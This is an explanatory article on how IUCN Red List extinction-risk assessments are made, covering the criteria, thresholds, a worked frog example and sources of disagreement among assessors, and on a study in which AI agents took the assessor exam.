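# AI agents on the IUCN Red List assessor exam, and AI assistance in extinction risk assessment

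## The Red List and why its assessments fall behind

Shane Weisz, Michael Dales, Sadiq Jaffer, Steven Bachman and Anil Madhavapeddy (2026) tested AI systems on the official exam for people who assess species for the IUCN Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's list of species by risk of global extinction. In their preprint, *Evaluating AI agents on the IUCN Red List assessor exam*, posted in November 2026, the best system averaged 96%, above the pass mark of 75%. A model they ran on a single desktop computer also passed.

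The result matters because IUCN has far too few people to assess all the species waiting. Each assessment takes expert time, much of it unpaid.

### What the list is and who uses it

IUCN, a union of governments and conservation organisations, began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s, in volumes called Red Data Books. *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, a 2026 review by Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, traces how those books became the present system. By the 1980s the Species Survival Commission, IUCN's network of species experts, wanted a more objective and consistent method, and in 1987 it asked the biologist Georgina Mace to lead the work. IUCN's council adopted the resulting numerical rules in 1994. It revised them in 2000, after complaints about how they handled commercially exploited marine species, and they have not changed since 2001. The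 manual for applying them, the Guidelines, has meanwhile been updated 16 times.

An assessment is the documented judgement that places a species in a Red List category. From lowest risk to highest, the categories are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild (alive only in captivity, in cultivation or outside its natural range) and Extinct. "Threatened" covers Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. A species enters these three categories by meeting numerical thresholds for criteria such as population decline or small range. Two other labels are not part of this scale. Assessors use Data Deficient when there is too little information to infer anything about a species' risk, so such a species may be safe or nearly extinct. Not Evaluated means that nobody has assessed the species against the rules, which is true of most species.

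The name "Red List" misleads people because the list also includes species in no particular danger. The sei whale and the Arabian oryx are still on the list after the update of December 2026, although Varona (2026), in *Tachan de la Lista Roja dos especies, pero otras peligran*, reported that IUCN had removed them. The whale moved from Endangered to Vulnerable after its mature population rose from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to 45,000. The oryx, which was extinct in the wild in the 1970s and has since been reintroduced from captive herds, moved from Vulnerable to Near Threatened, the category just below the threatened ones.

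A Red List category has no legal force of its own, but Akçakaya and colleagues list many groups that base decisions on it. Governments use it when they propose changes to the species covered by CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade, and more than 100 countries have published national red lists, often using IUCN's rules. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity track their progress with the Red List Index, which is computed from changes in species' categories over time. Companies use Red List data to screen the effects of their operations, and funders such as the Global Environment Facility use it to decide where money goes. A wrong or outdated category can therefore lead to bad decisions in any of these areas.

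### How an assessment reaches publication

In April 2026 IUCN announced that the emperor penguin had moved from Near Threatened to Endangered. IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) names the people behind the change, so the penguin is a convenient species to follow through the Red List procedure. An annex to IUCN's rules for 2017–2020 (IUCN, 2016) divides the procedure into five steps: pre-assessment, assessment, review, submission and publication.

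Pre-assessment means gathering evidence, and under the rules, this should cover the species' whole global range. The evidence can come from journal papers, unpublished reports, databases, maps or satellite images. IUCN calls the people who supply it Contributors. For the emperor penguin, satellite images indicated a loss of around 10% of the population, or more than 20,000 adults, between 2009 and 2018. Population models covering a wide range of climate scenarios project that the population will halve by the 2080s as sea ice breaks up earlier, and the new category is based on that projection.

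Assessors then apply the criteria to the evidence and draft the assessment. The penguin's assessors came from the Penguin Specialist Group, one of many such groups in the Species Survival Commission, whose members are volunteers. NECCA's *Assessment process*, IUCN's description of the procedure on the website of a Greek government agency, lists what a draft must include besides the category: a text explaining why the species belongs in it, standard codes for the species' habitats and threats, and a distribution map. All of this goes into the Species Information Service, IUCN's database for assessments. Anyone with sufficient knowledge of a species can draft and submit an assessment, even without formal membership.

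When a project covers hundreds of species, the drafting often happens at a workshop. Paid project staff compile the data and draft maps beforehand, and invited experts correct them and agree on categories. The experts are volunteers, according to *IUCN Red List assessments* by the Marine Biodiversity Unit, a group at Old Dominion University in Virginia that runs such workshops for sea life.

A Red List Authority, the body that IUCN appoints for a particular group of species, is responsible for review. The authority for birds is BirdLife International, a partnership of conservation organisations that coordinated the penguin assessment. At least one reviewer has to agree that the assessors read the data correctly and handled uncertainty properly. IUCN bars an assessment's assessors and contributors from reviewing it. The database includes a calculator that works out which criteria a set of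 estimates meets. If the assessors did not use it, the reviewer also has to check that they applied the rules correctly and that the numbers match the category. Some groups ask for more than the minimum. According to the Marine Biodiversity Unit's *MBU Red List Workshops*, each of the unit's assessments goes to two people, an expert on the species and an expert on the criteria.

Employees of the Red List Unit, the IUCN office in Cambridge, UK, that manages the list, check assessments next. How closely they look depends on where an assessment came from. Under the 2016 annex, they make random checks on assessments sent in by a Red List Authority. They check even less when a project's own staff should already have done so, and concentrate on overlooked errors and consistency between projects. Assessments from outside these networks often arrive unreviewed, so the unit checks their quality and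 finds a reviewer itself. It returns poor ones with reasons. For a typical assessment, then, the volunteer reviewer may be the only person other than its authors who reads all of it carefully. If that reviewer is tired or rushed, a mistake in applying the criteria has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

Accepted assessments appear in the next update of the website. If staff have not finished checking an assessment by the cut-off date, it waits for the following update. IUCN posted the penguin and seal assessments on a pre-publication page in April, with full publication to follow later in the year. Readers who disagree with a published category can petition against it.

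NECCA says review alone normally takes three months, and the Marine Biodiversity Unit expects an average of at least a year between a workshop and publication. Contested species take longer. In Discover Wildlife's *The IUCN Red List*, Craig Hilton-Taylor of IUCN recalls that the latest reassessment of the white rhinoceros began in 2014 and was not published until 2020, because the assessors had to collect data from across Africa and agree on an approach. Most new plant and fungus entries, however, go through in a few weeks, according to Discover Wildlife.

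### Coverage and backlog

According to the totals Varona reports, the update of 3 December 2026 brought the list to 180,090 species, of which 50,633 (28%) are threatened. That percentage can't be applied to all species, because assessors have never sampled species evenly.

The Red List is growing by roughly 6,500 species a year. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) put the total at 172,620 in October 2025, and Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) put it at 175,909 in July 2026. By December 2026, the total had risen by 7,470 from the October 2025 figure, in just under fourteen months. IUCN long aimed for 160,000 species. NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, written when that was still the goal, lists more trained experts and many more assessments each year as the conditions for reaching it. IUCN has since passed that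 mark and raised the target to 260,000. At the recent pace, the remaining 80,000 or so would take about twelve years.

Red List coverage varies widely between groups of organisms. In the 2025 data that Akçakaya and colleagues used, vertebrates made up 38% of assessed species, although they are a small fraction of animal diversity. The list included 29,682 invertebrates, just under 2% of the roughly 1.5 million that zoologists have described. It includes very few fungi. Plants had the most entries, 76,864, but Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues put the share of plant species assessed at less than 20%.

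Trees are better assessed than most other plants. Botanic Gardens Conservation International (BGCI), a network of botanic gardens, runs the Global Tree Assessment, which set out to cover every tree species. BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) reports more than 1,300 tree assessments in the December update, over 700 of them for species from Brazil. About 95% of countries and territories now have more than four-fifths of their native tree species assessed. Trees must by now account for well over half the plants on the list. An organised campaign can close a gap of this size, but orchids, grasses and most other plants have had no comparable campaign.

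The backlog also includes outdated assessments. Every assessment officially goes out of date after ten years, and Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues report that over 30% are at least that old. Based on the December total, that would be more than 54,000 species. Keeping the present list current would take about 18,000 reassessments a year, nearly three times the number of species IUCN has been adding annually, and each new species slightly increases the number needed.

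 The ageing is arguably a harder problem than the missing species, since it never ends.

### Money and people

According to an IUCN account published by NECCA, projects making the first assessment of a large group of species have raised substantial funds, but money for reassessments is likely to be "extremely constrained", as are the number of people available and the hours they can spare. Yet the Red List Index depends on reassessments, because measuring a trend requires data from at least two points in time.

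IUCN advises projects to put most effort into species already listed as threatened or Near Threatened, and to look among Least Concern and Data Deficient species only for those whose category might change with new information. Least Concern species far from any threshold come last. A twelve-year-old assessment of a common weed is therefore not a serious problem, and some of the out-of-date 30% probably reflects a deliberate choice.

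A species can decline while everyone believes it is safe. The Antarctic fur seal went straight from Least Concern to Endangered in April 2026. Its mature population had fallen from an estimated 2,187,000 in 1999 to 944,000 in 2025, as warming seas pushed the krill it eats into deeper water. Fur seals are large and breed on beaches where scientists count them, but far fewer people would be monitoring a beetle or a sedge in similar decline.

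IUCN's members adopted a resolution titled "IUCN Red List solvency and private-sector initiatives" at their congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. Its sponsors included WWF's US branch, Conservation International and Uzbekistan's environment ministry. The explanatory memorandum that IUCN (2025) published with the motion is mostly about companies. Each business that wants to use Red List data commercially currently negotiates its own agreement with IUCN. The sponsors argue that this works for single firms but not for projects that span whole sectors or supply chains, and that some members have given up on using the data because of the cost and the contracts. They want a breakdown of what the data cost to produce and maintain, and a task force to look for a better arrangement.

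That could eventually bring in steadier income, but the memorandum offers no new money for assessments. The request for a cost breakdown also suggests that the members lacked one they could plan with, so it is hard to say how much a faster or cheaper assessment method would save.

### Language models, agents and open weights

Software already does part of the work. In addition to the calculator in IUCN's database, assessors can use sRedList, a web platform that helps them prepare data and automates parts of the analysis. These tools handle numbers and maps, but assessors also spend a great deal of time on text. They read reports, work out which rule applies, write the justification, and check that the paragraph on threats agrees with the category. Until recently, software was not much use for these tasks.

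A large language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to text with text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a passage. Further training shapes it to answer questions and follow instructions. What the model has learned about a subject, such as the Red List criteria, is spread across those parameters and not stored as text it can look up. When its training covered a subject badly, it can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

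An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can work through a task in steps. The model writes an action, such as a search through a folder of documents. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes another action or a final answer. To answer a question about a bird's rate of decline, an agent could find the relevant passage in the Guidelines and calculate the percentage with a few lines of code, instead of relying on memory. It can still misread the passage or search for the wrong thing.

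Models also differ in where they run. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the parameters of their leading models, so users have to send their questions and any attached documents to an outside data centre. Users can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash, the model that passed the exam on a desktop machine, is open-weight, so an assessor could give it an unpublished draft without sending the file to an outside data centre.

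## How a species is placed in a threat category

The numerical thresholds for the three threatened categories fall under five criteria. Criterion A covers population decline, B a small range, C a population that is small and shrinking, D a very small population or range, and E a calculated probability of extinction.

The arithmetic is mostly easy, but applying the definitions is harder. Every measurement has a technical definition, which often differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and the thresholds only make sense for numbers that fit that definition. The current Guidelines (IUCN 2024) attribute most mistakes in using the criteria to assessors misapplying the definitions.

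### What assessors measure

Population size on the Red List means the number of mature individuals, which are those capable of reproducing. This excludes juveniles, animals too old to breed, and plants so thinly scattered that pollen will never reach them. The count can also depend on how a species breeds. If a strictly monogamous species has 100 breeding males and 500 breeding females, only 100 pairs can form, so the number of mature individuals may be as low as 200, which is Endangered under criterion D. If another 400 males could have bred but didn't that year, the number is 1,000, which is just too many for Vulnerable under that criterion. For fungi, IUCN suggests a rougher convention, in which an assessor might count each visible fruiting body as ten mature individuals, as long as the fruiting bodies are at least ten metres apart.

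**Generation length** is the average age of the parents of the current newborns. Assessors measure declines over generations because a long-lived species can decline as fast as a short-lived one but recovers much more slowly. If adults die and breed at steady rates, generation length is approximately the age at first breeding plus 1/(annual adult death rate). A frog species that first breeds at age two and loses a quarter of its adults each year has a generation length of about 2 + 1/0.25 = 6 years. For a hunted or fished species, assessors use the generation length from before exploitation began. Exploitation tends to shorten generations by removing older animals, and assessors who used the shorter figure would measure the decline over fewer years and find a smaller one.

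To measure a species' **extent of occurrence**, an assessor draws the shortest continuous boundary around all the sites where the species now lives, usually as a polygon with no inward corners, and calculates the area inside. The polygon may include farmland, towns or open sea, because extent of occurrence is meant to show how widely the risk is spread. One fire or disease outbreak is less likely to reach every site if the sites are far apart.

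**Area of occupancy** is the area the species actually occupies. The assessor lays a grid of 2 km by 2 km squares over the map and adds up the area of the squares that contain the species. The result depends on the size of the squares. On one map in the Guidelines, a species occupies 10 km² on a grid of 1 km squares, 24 km² on the standard grid and 48 km² on a grid of 4 km squares. One threshold in criterion D is 20 km², so an assessor who used the 1 km grid could list a species that doesn't qualify.

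A **location** is an area in which a single threatening event could rapidly affect every individual of the species living there. Ten ponds downstream of the same mine may therefore count as one location, while a large forest may contain several if different projects threaten different parts of it. Locations cannot be counted for a species that faces no plausible threat.

A species is **severely fragmented** if more than half of its individuals, or more than half of its occupied habitat, is in patches that are both isolated and too small to support a viable population. For many vertebrates, a patch with fewer than 100 individuals may be too small. Whether a patch is isolated depends on how far the species can travel. A species with dozens of tiny patches isn't severely fragmented if most of its members live in one large patch.

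A **continuing decline** is a recent, current or projected decline that is likely to go on unless somebody intervenes. For criterion B and one part of criterion C, any rate of decline is enough. The "reduction" in criterion A is different because it is a percentage over a fixed period and may already have stopped. Assessors can count a continuing decline that hasn't started yet only if they are highly certain that it will.

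### The thresholds

The numbers below come from IUCN's *Summary of the Five Criteria (A-E)*. When a period is given in both years and generations, the longer one applies, up to 100 years into the future.

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** Reduction over 10 years or 3 generations; causes reversible, understood and ended | ≥ 90% | ≥ 70% | ≥ 50% |
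| **A2, A3, A4** Reduction over 10 years or 3 generations; all other cases | ≥ 80% | ≥ 50% | ≥ 30% |
| **B1** Extent of occurrence | < 100 km² | < 5,000 km² | < 20,000 km² |
| **B2** Area of occupancy | < 10 km² | < 500 km² | < 2,000 km² |
| **B, condition (a)** Severely fragmented, or number of locations | 1 | ≤ 5 | ≤ 10 |
| **C** Mature individuals | < 250 | < 2,500 | < 10,000 |
| **C1** Continuing decline of at least | 25% in 3 years or 1 generation | 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | 10% in 10 years or 3 generations |
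| **C2a(i)** Mature individuals in each subpopulation | ≤ 50 | ≤ 250 | ≤ 1,000 |
| **C2a(ii)** Share of mature individuals in one subpopulation | 90–100% | 95–100% | 100% |
| **D** Mature individuals | < 50 | < 250 | < 1,000 (D1) |
| **D2** Very restricted range, with a plausible threat that could quickly make the species Critically Endangered or Extinct | – | – | typically < 20 km² occupied, or ≤ 5 locations |
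| **E** Probability of extinction in the wild | ≥ 50% in 10 years or 3 generations | ≥ 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | ≥ 10% in 100 years |

Under criterion A, A1 and A2 cover past population reductions, A3 covers future ones, and A4 covers a period that includes both past and future. A1 has higher thresholds because, for the same reduction, a species is in less danger if the causes have stopped than if they are continuing.

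To qualify under criterion B, a species must have a small range and meet at least two of three conditions: (a) severe fragmentation or few locations, (b) continuing decline, and (c) extreme fluctuations, typically tenfold swings in numbers or range. Under (b), the decline can be in (i) extent of occurrence, (ii) area of occupancy, (iii) the area or quality of habitat, (iv) the number of locations or subpopulations, or (v) the number of mature individuals. These letters and numerals appear in the code published beside a species' category.

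Criterion C similarly requires a small population that is in continuing decline. The decline must reach the rates listed for C1 or, under C2, can be at any rate if the population also shows one of the subpopulation patterns or extreme fluctuations. A subpopulation is a group that exchanges very few members with others, typically no more than one successful migrant a year. Under criterion D, a population under 50 is Critically Endangered whether or not it is shrinking. Criterion E requires a model of the species' chances of survival, and few species have enough data to build one.

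Assessors apply every criterion that the data permit and assign the highest resulting category, not an average. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this to emergency room doctors, who treat a patient's worst symptom even if other signs are healthy. Meeting one criterion is enough. Criterion B needs no population count, so an assessor can use it to list a beetle known only from its distribution and the state of its habitat. This probably helps explain why assessors use criterion B more than any other. The rule also gives a well-studied species more chances to qualify than a poorly known one that is in just as much danger.

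IUCN acknowledges that the exact cut-offs have no deep theoretical basis. It set the highest threshold for population reduction at 90% because, with a higher one, a species might go extinct before anyone could list it. It raised the lowest threshold from 20% to 30% so that assessors would be less likely to mistake ordinary fluctuations for a decline.

### A worked example

A hypothetical forest frog with the six-year generation length calculated above has an extent of occurrence of 4,200 km² and an area of occupancy of 380 km². It lives in four locations, and plantation companies are still clearing its forest. Surveys put the population at 2,100 mature individuals, down 22% over two generations (12 years) and 31% over three (18 years). Nothing suggests that the decline is about to stop.

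*Criterion A.* The clearing continues, so A2 applies. A 31% reduction passes the 30% threshold for Vulnerable but falls well short of the 50% for Endangered. If the clearing had ended, and its effects were understood and reversible, the assessor would have to use A1, and the frog wouldn't qualify as threatened under this criterion.

Under criterion B, the frog's extent of occurrence is below the Endangered limit of 5,000 km², and its area of occupancy is below the limit of 500 km². Its four locations meet condition (a), and its shrinking forest habitat meets condition (b)(iii). The frog is Endangered under B1ab(iii)+2ab(iii).

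Under criterion C, the frog is again Endangered because its population is below 2,500 and its 22% decline over two generations is more than the 20% that C1 requires.

The frog's population of 2,100 mature individuals is too large for criterion D or D1. With four locations, it might meet D2 if some threat could wipe it out very quickly, but D2 leads only to Vulnerable. Nobody has built a model for criterion E.

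The frog is therefore Endangered, and its full code is B1ab(iii,v)+2ab(iii,v); C1. The code includes "v" because a decline in the number of mature individuals also counts under B. The code lists only the criteria for the highest category, so A2 goes in the written justification instead.

The same trend makes the frog Endangered under C1 but only Vulnerable under A2 because C1, which applies only to populations that are already small, has lower thresholds for decline. The two percentages describe the same steady decline: if 78% of the population remains after two generations, 0.78 to the power of 3/2, or 69%, remains after three.

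If the frog had six locations instead of four, it would drop to Vulnerable under criterion B, because the limit for Endangered is five. It would still be Endangered under C1, which doesn't depend on the number of locations. Its overall category would therefore stay the same, but its code would list only C1.

But C1 depends on the surveys. If nobody had counted frogs over the years, and the assessor had worked out the 22% from the amount of forest lost, the evidence would be too weak for C1. The category would then depend entirely on how somebody counted locations, because under B the frog would still be Endangered with four locations but Vulnerable with six.

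Assessors can move a listed species to a lower threat category only after it has not met the criteria for its current category for five years, unless the original listing was a mistake. Moves to a higher category take effect without delay.

### Where judgement enters

To count locations, an assessor first chooses the threat. If companies clear the frog's forest in large blocks, a location is the area that one project could rapidly destroy. If smallholders clear it a field at a time, a location is the area likely to be lost within one generation or three years, whichever is longer. For a species with several threats, IUCN tells assessors to use the one with the largest product of probability and damage, but also to use whichever serious threat gives the fewest locations. Those can be different threats, so two careful assessors could reasonably count four locations and six for the same species.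 Assessors also have to choose among the Guidelines' four ways of handling parts of the range that face no threat.

Assessors must also grade their evidence. From strongest to weakest, the grades are observed, estimated or projected, inferred, and suspected. A full census is an observation, and a total calculated from sample counts is an estimate. An inference relies on indirect evidence of the same general kind, such as a fall in catches used as evidence of a fall in fish numbers. A suspicion relies on evidence measured in different units, such as the percentage of forest lost used in place of the percentage of animals lost. Suspected reductions are enough for criterion A. Declines under B and C2 must be at least inferred, and declines under C1 at least estimated. If the evidence is below the minimum grade, the species doesn't meet the criterion, even if the decline is large enough.

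The boundary between grades of evidence is not always sharp. Catch statistics support only an inference if the assessor has to assume how hard people were fishing. With data on fishing effort, efficiency and areas fished, the same calculation becomes an estimate, and the assessor can consider criterion C1.

Even good counts leave room for choice if they don't cover the right years. In one of IUCN's examples, surveyors estimated a population at 20,000 in 1961 and 14,000 in 1981. The species has a 20-year generation, and the assessment takes place in 2001, so the assessor needs the reduction from 1941 to 2001 and has to fill in the missing 40 years:

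- If the population was stable before 1961 and after 1981, the reduction is 30%.
- If it fell by the same percentage each year throughout, the reduction is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%.
- If it lost the same number of individuals each year, 300, it went from 26,000 to 8,000, a reduction of 69.2%.
- If the rate of loss doubled with each generation, from 15% to 30% to 60%, the reduction is about 76%.

Under A2, the first answer makes the species Vulnerable and the other three make it Endangered. IUCN expects assessors to choose the pattern of decline based on what they know about the threat. For instance, hunters who take a constant share of a population cause a constant percentage decline, while the loss of a similar area of habitat each year can cause a constant loss in numbers. An assessor with no basis for choosing can enter the whole range, 30% to 76%.

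Assessors can also misclassify a widespread species by extrapolating from one part of its range. In another of the Guidelines' examples, the Pacific population fell from 10,000 to 5,000, the Atlantic population grew from 8,000 to 9,000, and the Indian Ocean population fell from 12,000 to 2,000. The correct reduction is calculated from the totals, which fell from 30,000 to 16,000. This is a reduction of 46.7%, which makes the species Vulnerable. An assessor who knew only the Indian Ocean data and assumed that the rest of the world was similar would calculate a reduction of 83% and list the species as Critically Endangered.

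For any uncertain quantity, assessors enter a best estimate and a range of plausible values, such as a 90% confidence interval. If the range crosses a threshold, they have to decide how to classify the species. An assessor with a precautionary attitude lists a species as threatened unless it is very unlikely to be, while one with an evidentiary attitude does so only when there is strong evidence that it is. IUCN asks for a "precautionary but realistic" attitude and advises against worst-case reasoning. It suggests a setting between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is the middle and lower numbers mean more caution.

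That is only slightly cautious. Yet IUCN also recommends that assessors choose the higher category when the plausible values point to two or more threatened categories. Suppose the frog's population is most likely 2,600 but could be between 2,300 and 2,900. The best estimate makes it Vulnerable under C1, while the lower end makes it Endangered. Choosing the higher category gives Endangered, but a setting so close to the middle might well give Vulnerable. Only one category appears in the listing, so readers have to open the documentation to find out that the other was also plausible.

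Data Deficient is for cases where even a rough range of plausible values doesn't help to place the species. IUCN warns that the temptation to use it can be strong and tells assessors to do so only when there is no real alternative. A beetle might have confirmed records from two squares of the standard grid, so that it occupies at least 8 km², which is under the limit for Critically Endangered. If there are also 30,000 km² of suitable habitat that nobody has searched, the beetle could just as well be common and safe. Data Deficient is then right, provided no other criterion applies, because the plausible values run from one end of the scale to the other. If loggers have since reduced the habitat to 1,500 km², Data Deficient is probably wrong, because every plausible value is below the limit for Vulnerable and the continuing loss of habitat would meet one of the two further conditions.

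The share of assessed species listed as Data Deficient has been falling for about ten years. Akçakaya and colleagues think the likely reasons are better data and clearer guidance on the category.

### How often human assessors disagree

Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005), in *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols*, tested whether different people reach the same answer from the same evidence. They gave 18 assessors identical information on 13 species and had them estimate the values required by the classification systems of the IUCN, the conservation organisation NatureServe, and Florida's wildlife agency. Under all three systems, ratings for several species ranged from low to high risk, depending on the assessor. The assessors tended to agree on which species belonged in the highest category (50–70%) and the lowest (20–40%), but agreed poorly about the ones in between.

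Everyone in that experiment had the same data, so the disagreement came from interpretation. The middle of the scale is also where disagreement does the most harm, because a species there can cross into or out of the threatened categories. Regan and colleagues concluded that users should be cautious about any assessment by a single person.

When assessors disagree, some of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which ones from the disagreement alone. Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, therefore tested assessments on species whose fate was already known. They chose 18 pairs of birds or mammals in which one species had died out and the other had survived, and had eight assessors apply the protocols to them. Individual performance varied substantially, but improved when the assessors used ranges instead of single values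 and combined their judgements. With both changes, the rankings matched the actual outcomes in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted them in 10–20%.

This is more encouraging for the criteria than for assessors who work alone. Akçakaya and colleagues trace the variation in tests of this kind to the step where assessors turn evidence into numbers, the same step that caused trouble with the frog. Both experiments are about twenty years old and used few species. IUCN has updated the Guidelines many times since, so assessors today may well agree more often.

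Published assessments show signs of the same problem. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* describes a statistical model that predicts reptiles' categories. Who assessed and reviewed a species affected its category in every major region except Oceania, where there were few assessors and few assessed species. In Madagascar and in the Nearctic, which covers most of North America, the published categories resembled those the model predicted for a scenario in which the most pessimistic assessors and reviewers handled every species. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because assessors usually specialise in one region or group of animals, which makes it hard to tell a pessimistic assessor from one whose species really are at high risk.

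Some disagreements between assessors follow national practice. *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* reports that assessors in South Africa and New Zealand count animals in fenced reserves as part of the wild population, while some Australian authorities don't. Leaving out South Africa's fenced reserves would lower the global count of African wild dogs by 5%, lions by 4% and cheetahs by 8%. These modest changes are enough to decide the category of a species close to a threshold. Under the current Guidelines, a population behind a fence that keeps out introduced predators can still count as wild, but no population does if it would die out within ten years without intensive care, such as feeding most of the animals.

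Clearer definitions can't fix every bias. The same article raises the possibility that some assessors resist moving a species to a lower category because they fear losing their project's funding.

Organisers of large projects look for inconsistencies before they publish. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* describes how a member of the global amphibian assessment's central team checked for species with very similar data but different categories. The team then resolved each discrepancy with the people who had supplied the data. Fifteen independent reviewers also took part between 2012 and 2022. A volunteer assessing one plant at home has no comparable set of species to check against.

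Training is the other common remedy. The article on fenced reserves called for an accredited online course as a prerequisite for assessors, and Akçakaya and colleagues now say online training is required for people who submit assessments. IUCN's course for assessors ends with the exam that Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues gave to AI agents.

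## The assessor exam and how the AI agents took it

IUCN put the course online in 2013 with The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity whose ConservationTraining website still hosts it. The course was voluntary then, and the IUCN Otter Specialist Group told its members in *IUCN/SSC Red List Training* (2013) that they could keep submitting assessments without the course or a certificate. By 2022 more than 12,500 people had enrolled, and training has since become a requirement. For regions with many would-be assessors, IUCN's *A Guide to Assessing Amphibians* (2024) recommends training workshops of three to five days, in person or online.

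### The course and its exam

The course is free, and people work through it at their own pace. IUCN gives these approximate times for its seven modules:

| Module | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the Red List is for | 30 minutes |
| 2 | How raw data become a published assessment | 40 minutes |
| 3 | Categories and criteria | 6 hours |
| 4 | Supporting information | 30 minutes |
| 5 | Distribution maps | 30 minutes |
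| 6 | The Species Information Service | 45 minutes |
| 7 | Regional and national red lists | 1 hour |

People who want to assess species for the global Red List take modules 1 to 6, which last just under nine hours in total. Module 3 takes up two-thirds of that time and covers the definitions and thresholds that assessors most often get wrong. People who work on a national or regional list take modules 1 to 3 and module 7. Each module has its own test, with a pass mark of 70%. IUCN recommends finishing the modules before the final exam but doesn't require it.

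The final exam has 25 questions and a three-hour limit. The pass mark is 75%, so a candidate needs 19 correct answers if every question counts equally. Global and regional assessors take different versions.

Candidates may consult the Guidelines and anything else they can find online. When Weisz took the exam in November 2025, they could also use AI. An open-book format suits the job, since no assessor needs to know the thresholds by heart. But a certificate shows only that somebody got enough answers right with whatever help they had. Now that AI agents can pass, a candidate could hand the whole exam to one and learn very little.

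Candidates can also retake the exam as often as they need, and the questions vary between attempts. This makes the exam easier to pass than the pass mark suggests. Someone who can answer 70% of the possible questions has about a one-in-three chance of getting 19 or more right on one attempt. If the questions are new each time, their chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 71%.

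Red List trainers, Red List Unit employees, and staff who manage assessment projects at IUCN or its partner institutions take a stricter, advanced exam. It is on a separate page and requires an enrolment key from the unit. IUCN sets the pass mark at 90%, which would mean 23 correct answers on a 25-question exam, but partner institutions can decide whether to hold their own staff to it.

### What the certificate allows

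A certificate alone does not entitle anyone to publish an assessment, because assessors also need to know the species, which no module teaches. Weisz, a computer scientist, passed the exam but noted that he still couldn't add his own assessments without becoming an expert on some species or joining one of IUCN's specialist groups.

An assessor with expertise and a certificate still has to get an assessment through the Red List Unit, which IUCN (2016) calls the gatekeeper. Assessments can come to the unit through a Red List Authority, through a project run by IUCN or a partner, or from individuals, universities and organisations with no connection to IUCN's expert network. If a Red List Authority exists for the species, its coordinator has to sign off the assessment, but after four weeks without a reply the unit may process it as it sees fit. Two of IUCN's technical committees can also check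 any assessment before publication.

Coordinators must make sure that assessors do several things the exam can't check. Under the IUCN Species Survival Commission's *Terms of Reference 2021-2025* (2020), every assessor signs a conflict-of-interest declaration. Assessors must also consult other specialists, inside and outside their group, and other interested parties. Under the 2016 rules, they must also take full account of past and present literature, including unpublished reports, and judge each work on its merits.

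So the exam is an early and fairly low hurdle. Passing it gives a reviewer some reason to expect that whoever drafted an assessment knows what a location is, for example, but the reviewer still has to check whether the locations were counted correctly.

### The pilot of November 2025

Weisz arrived in Cambridge in October 2025 to start a PhD in computer science under Madhavapeddy. By 18 November he had taken the course, passed the exam and had an AI agent take the exam too.

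He scored 80% himself, answering 20 of 25 questions correctly, and found the questions hard even with help from ChatGPT. His result is a poor guide to how well people do, because he was new to the subject, had AI assistance, and was only one candidate.

The agent he tested was Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programmers. It works in a folder on the user's computer, where it can read files, write and run programs, and start separate copies of itself for separate tasks. Weisz wanted it to have the same resources he had used in the exam. The set-up had six parts:

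1. **Questions and answers.** Weisz had Claude Code write one script to extract the questions from the exam's web page and another to extract the accepted answers from the page of an attempt he had already submitted. He collected five exams of 25 questions each.
2. **Documents.** Another script converted IUCN's guidance from PDF into plain text, which an agent can search, and saved the diagrams as images.
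3. **A skill file.** A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. This one directed the agent to the relevant official documents.
4. **A command for one question.** It instructed the agent to answer using the skill, and to give a final answer with short, clear reasons.
5. **A command for a whole exam.** It started 25 tasks in parallel, one per question. Each task began afresh, so whatever the agent read for one question did not clutter its work on another.
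6. **Grading.** A final script compared the agent's answers with the accepted ones.

The real questions are confidential, but an invented one shows how these parts are used together. Suppose surveyors counted 5,000 mature individuals of a lizard in 2005 and 3,000 in 2025. The generation length is ten years, the population has declined at a constant rate, and the causes of the decline have not stopped. What is the category under criterion A2?

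Following the skill file, the agent would search the Guidelines for the passage on calculating reductions. It would find that the reduction has to cover three generations. That is 30 years for this lizard, but the surveys are only 20 years apart. The share remaining after 30 years is 0.6 to the power of 30/20, or about 46%, so the reduction is about 54% and the lizard is Endangered. An agent that skipped the search might compare the two counts, get 40%, and answer Vulnerable.

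The grading script would check only whether the category was right, not the reasons for it. An agent that reached "Endangered" through two errors that cancelled out would get full credit.

Claude Code passed four of the five exams. Its average was 80%, the same as Weisz's score, and its best result was 88%. About one failure in five is expected at this level, because an agent that gets 80% of all questions right will reach the pass mark of 19 out of 25 about 78% of the time. The failure therefore doesn't show that the exam was harder than the others or that the agent has a particular weakness.

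Weisz attributed the wrong answers to the instructions and documents he had supplied rather than to a limit of the model. This was a guess at the time, and he later tested part of it.

### What changed by December

Weisz's next post, *Yes, AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam. What's next?*, is dated 3 December 2025. He had made small changes to the instructions and built a web app that showed the agent taking the exam. Running on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's larger models, Claude Code now passed all eight exams, averaging 86%.

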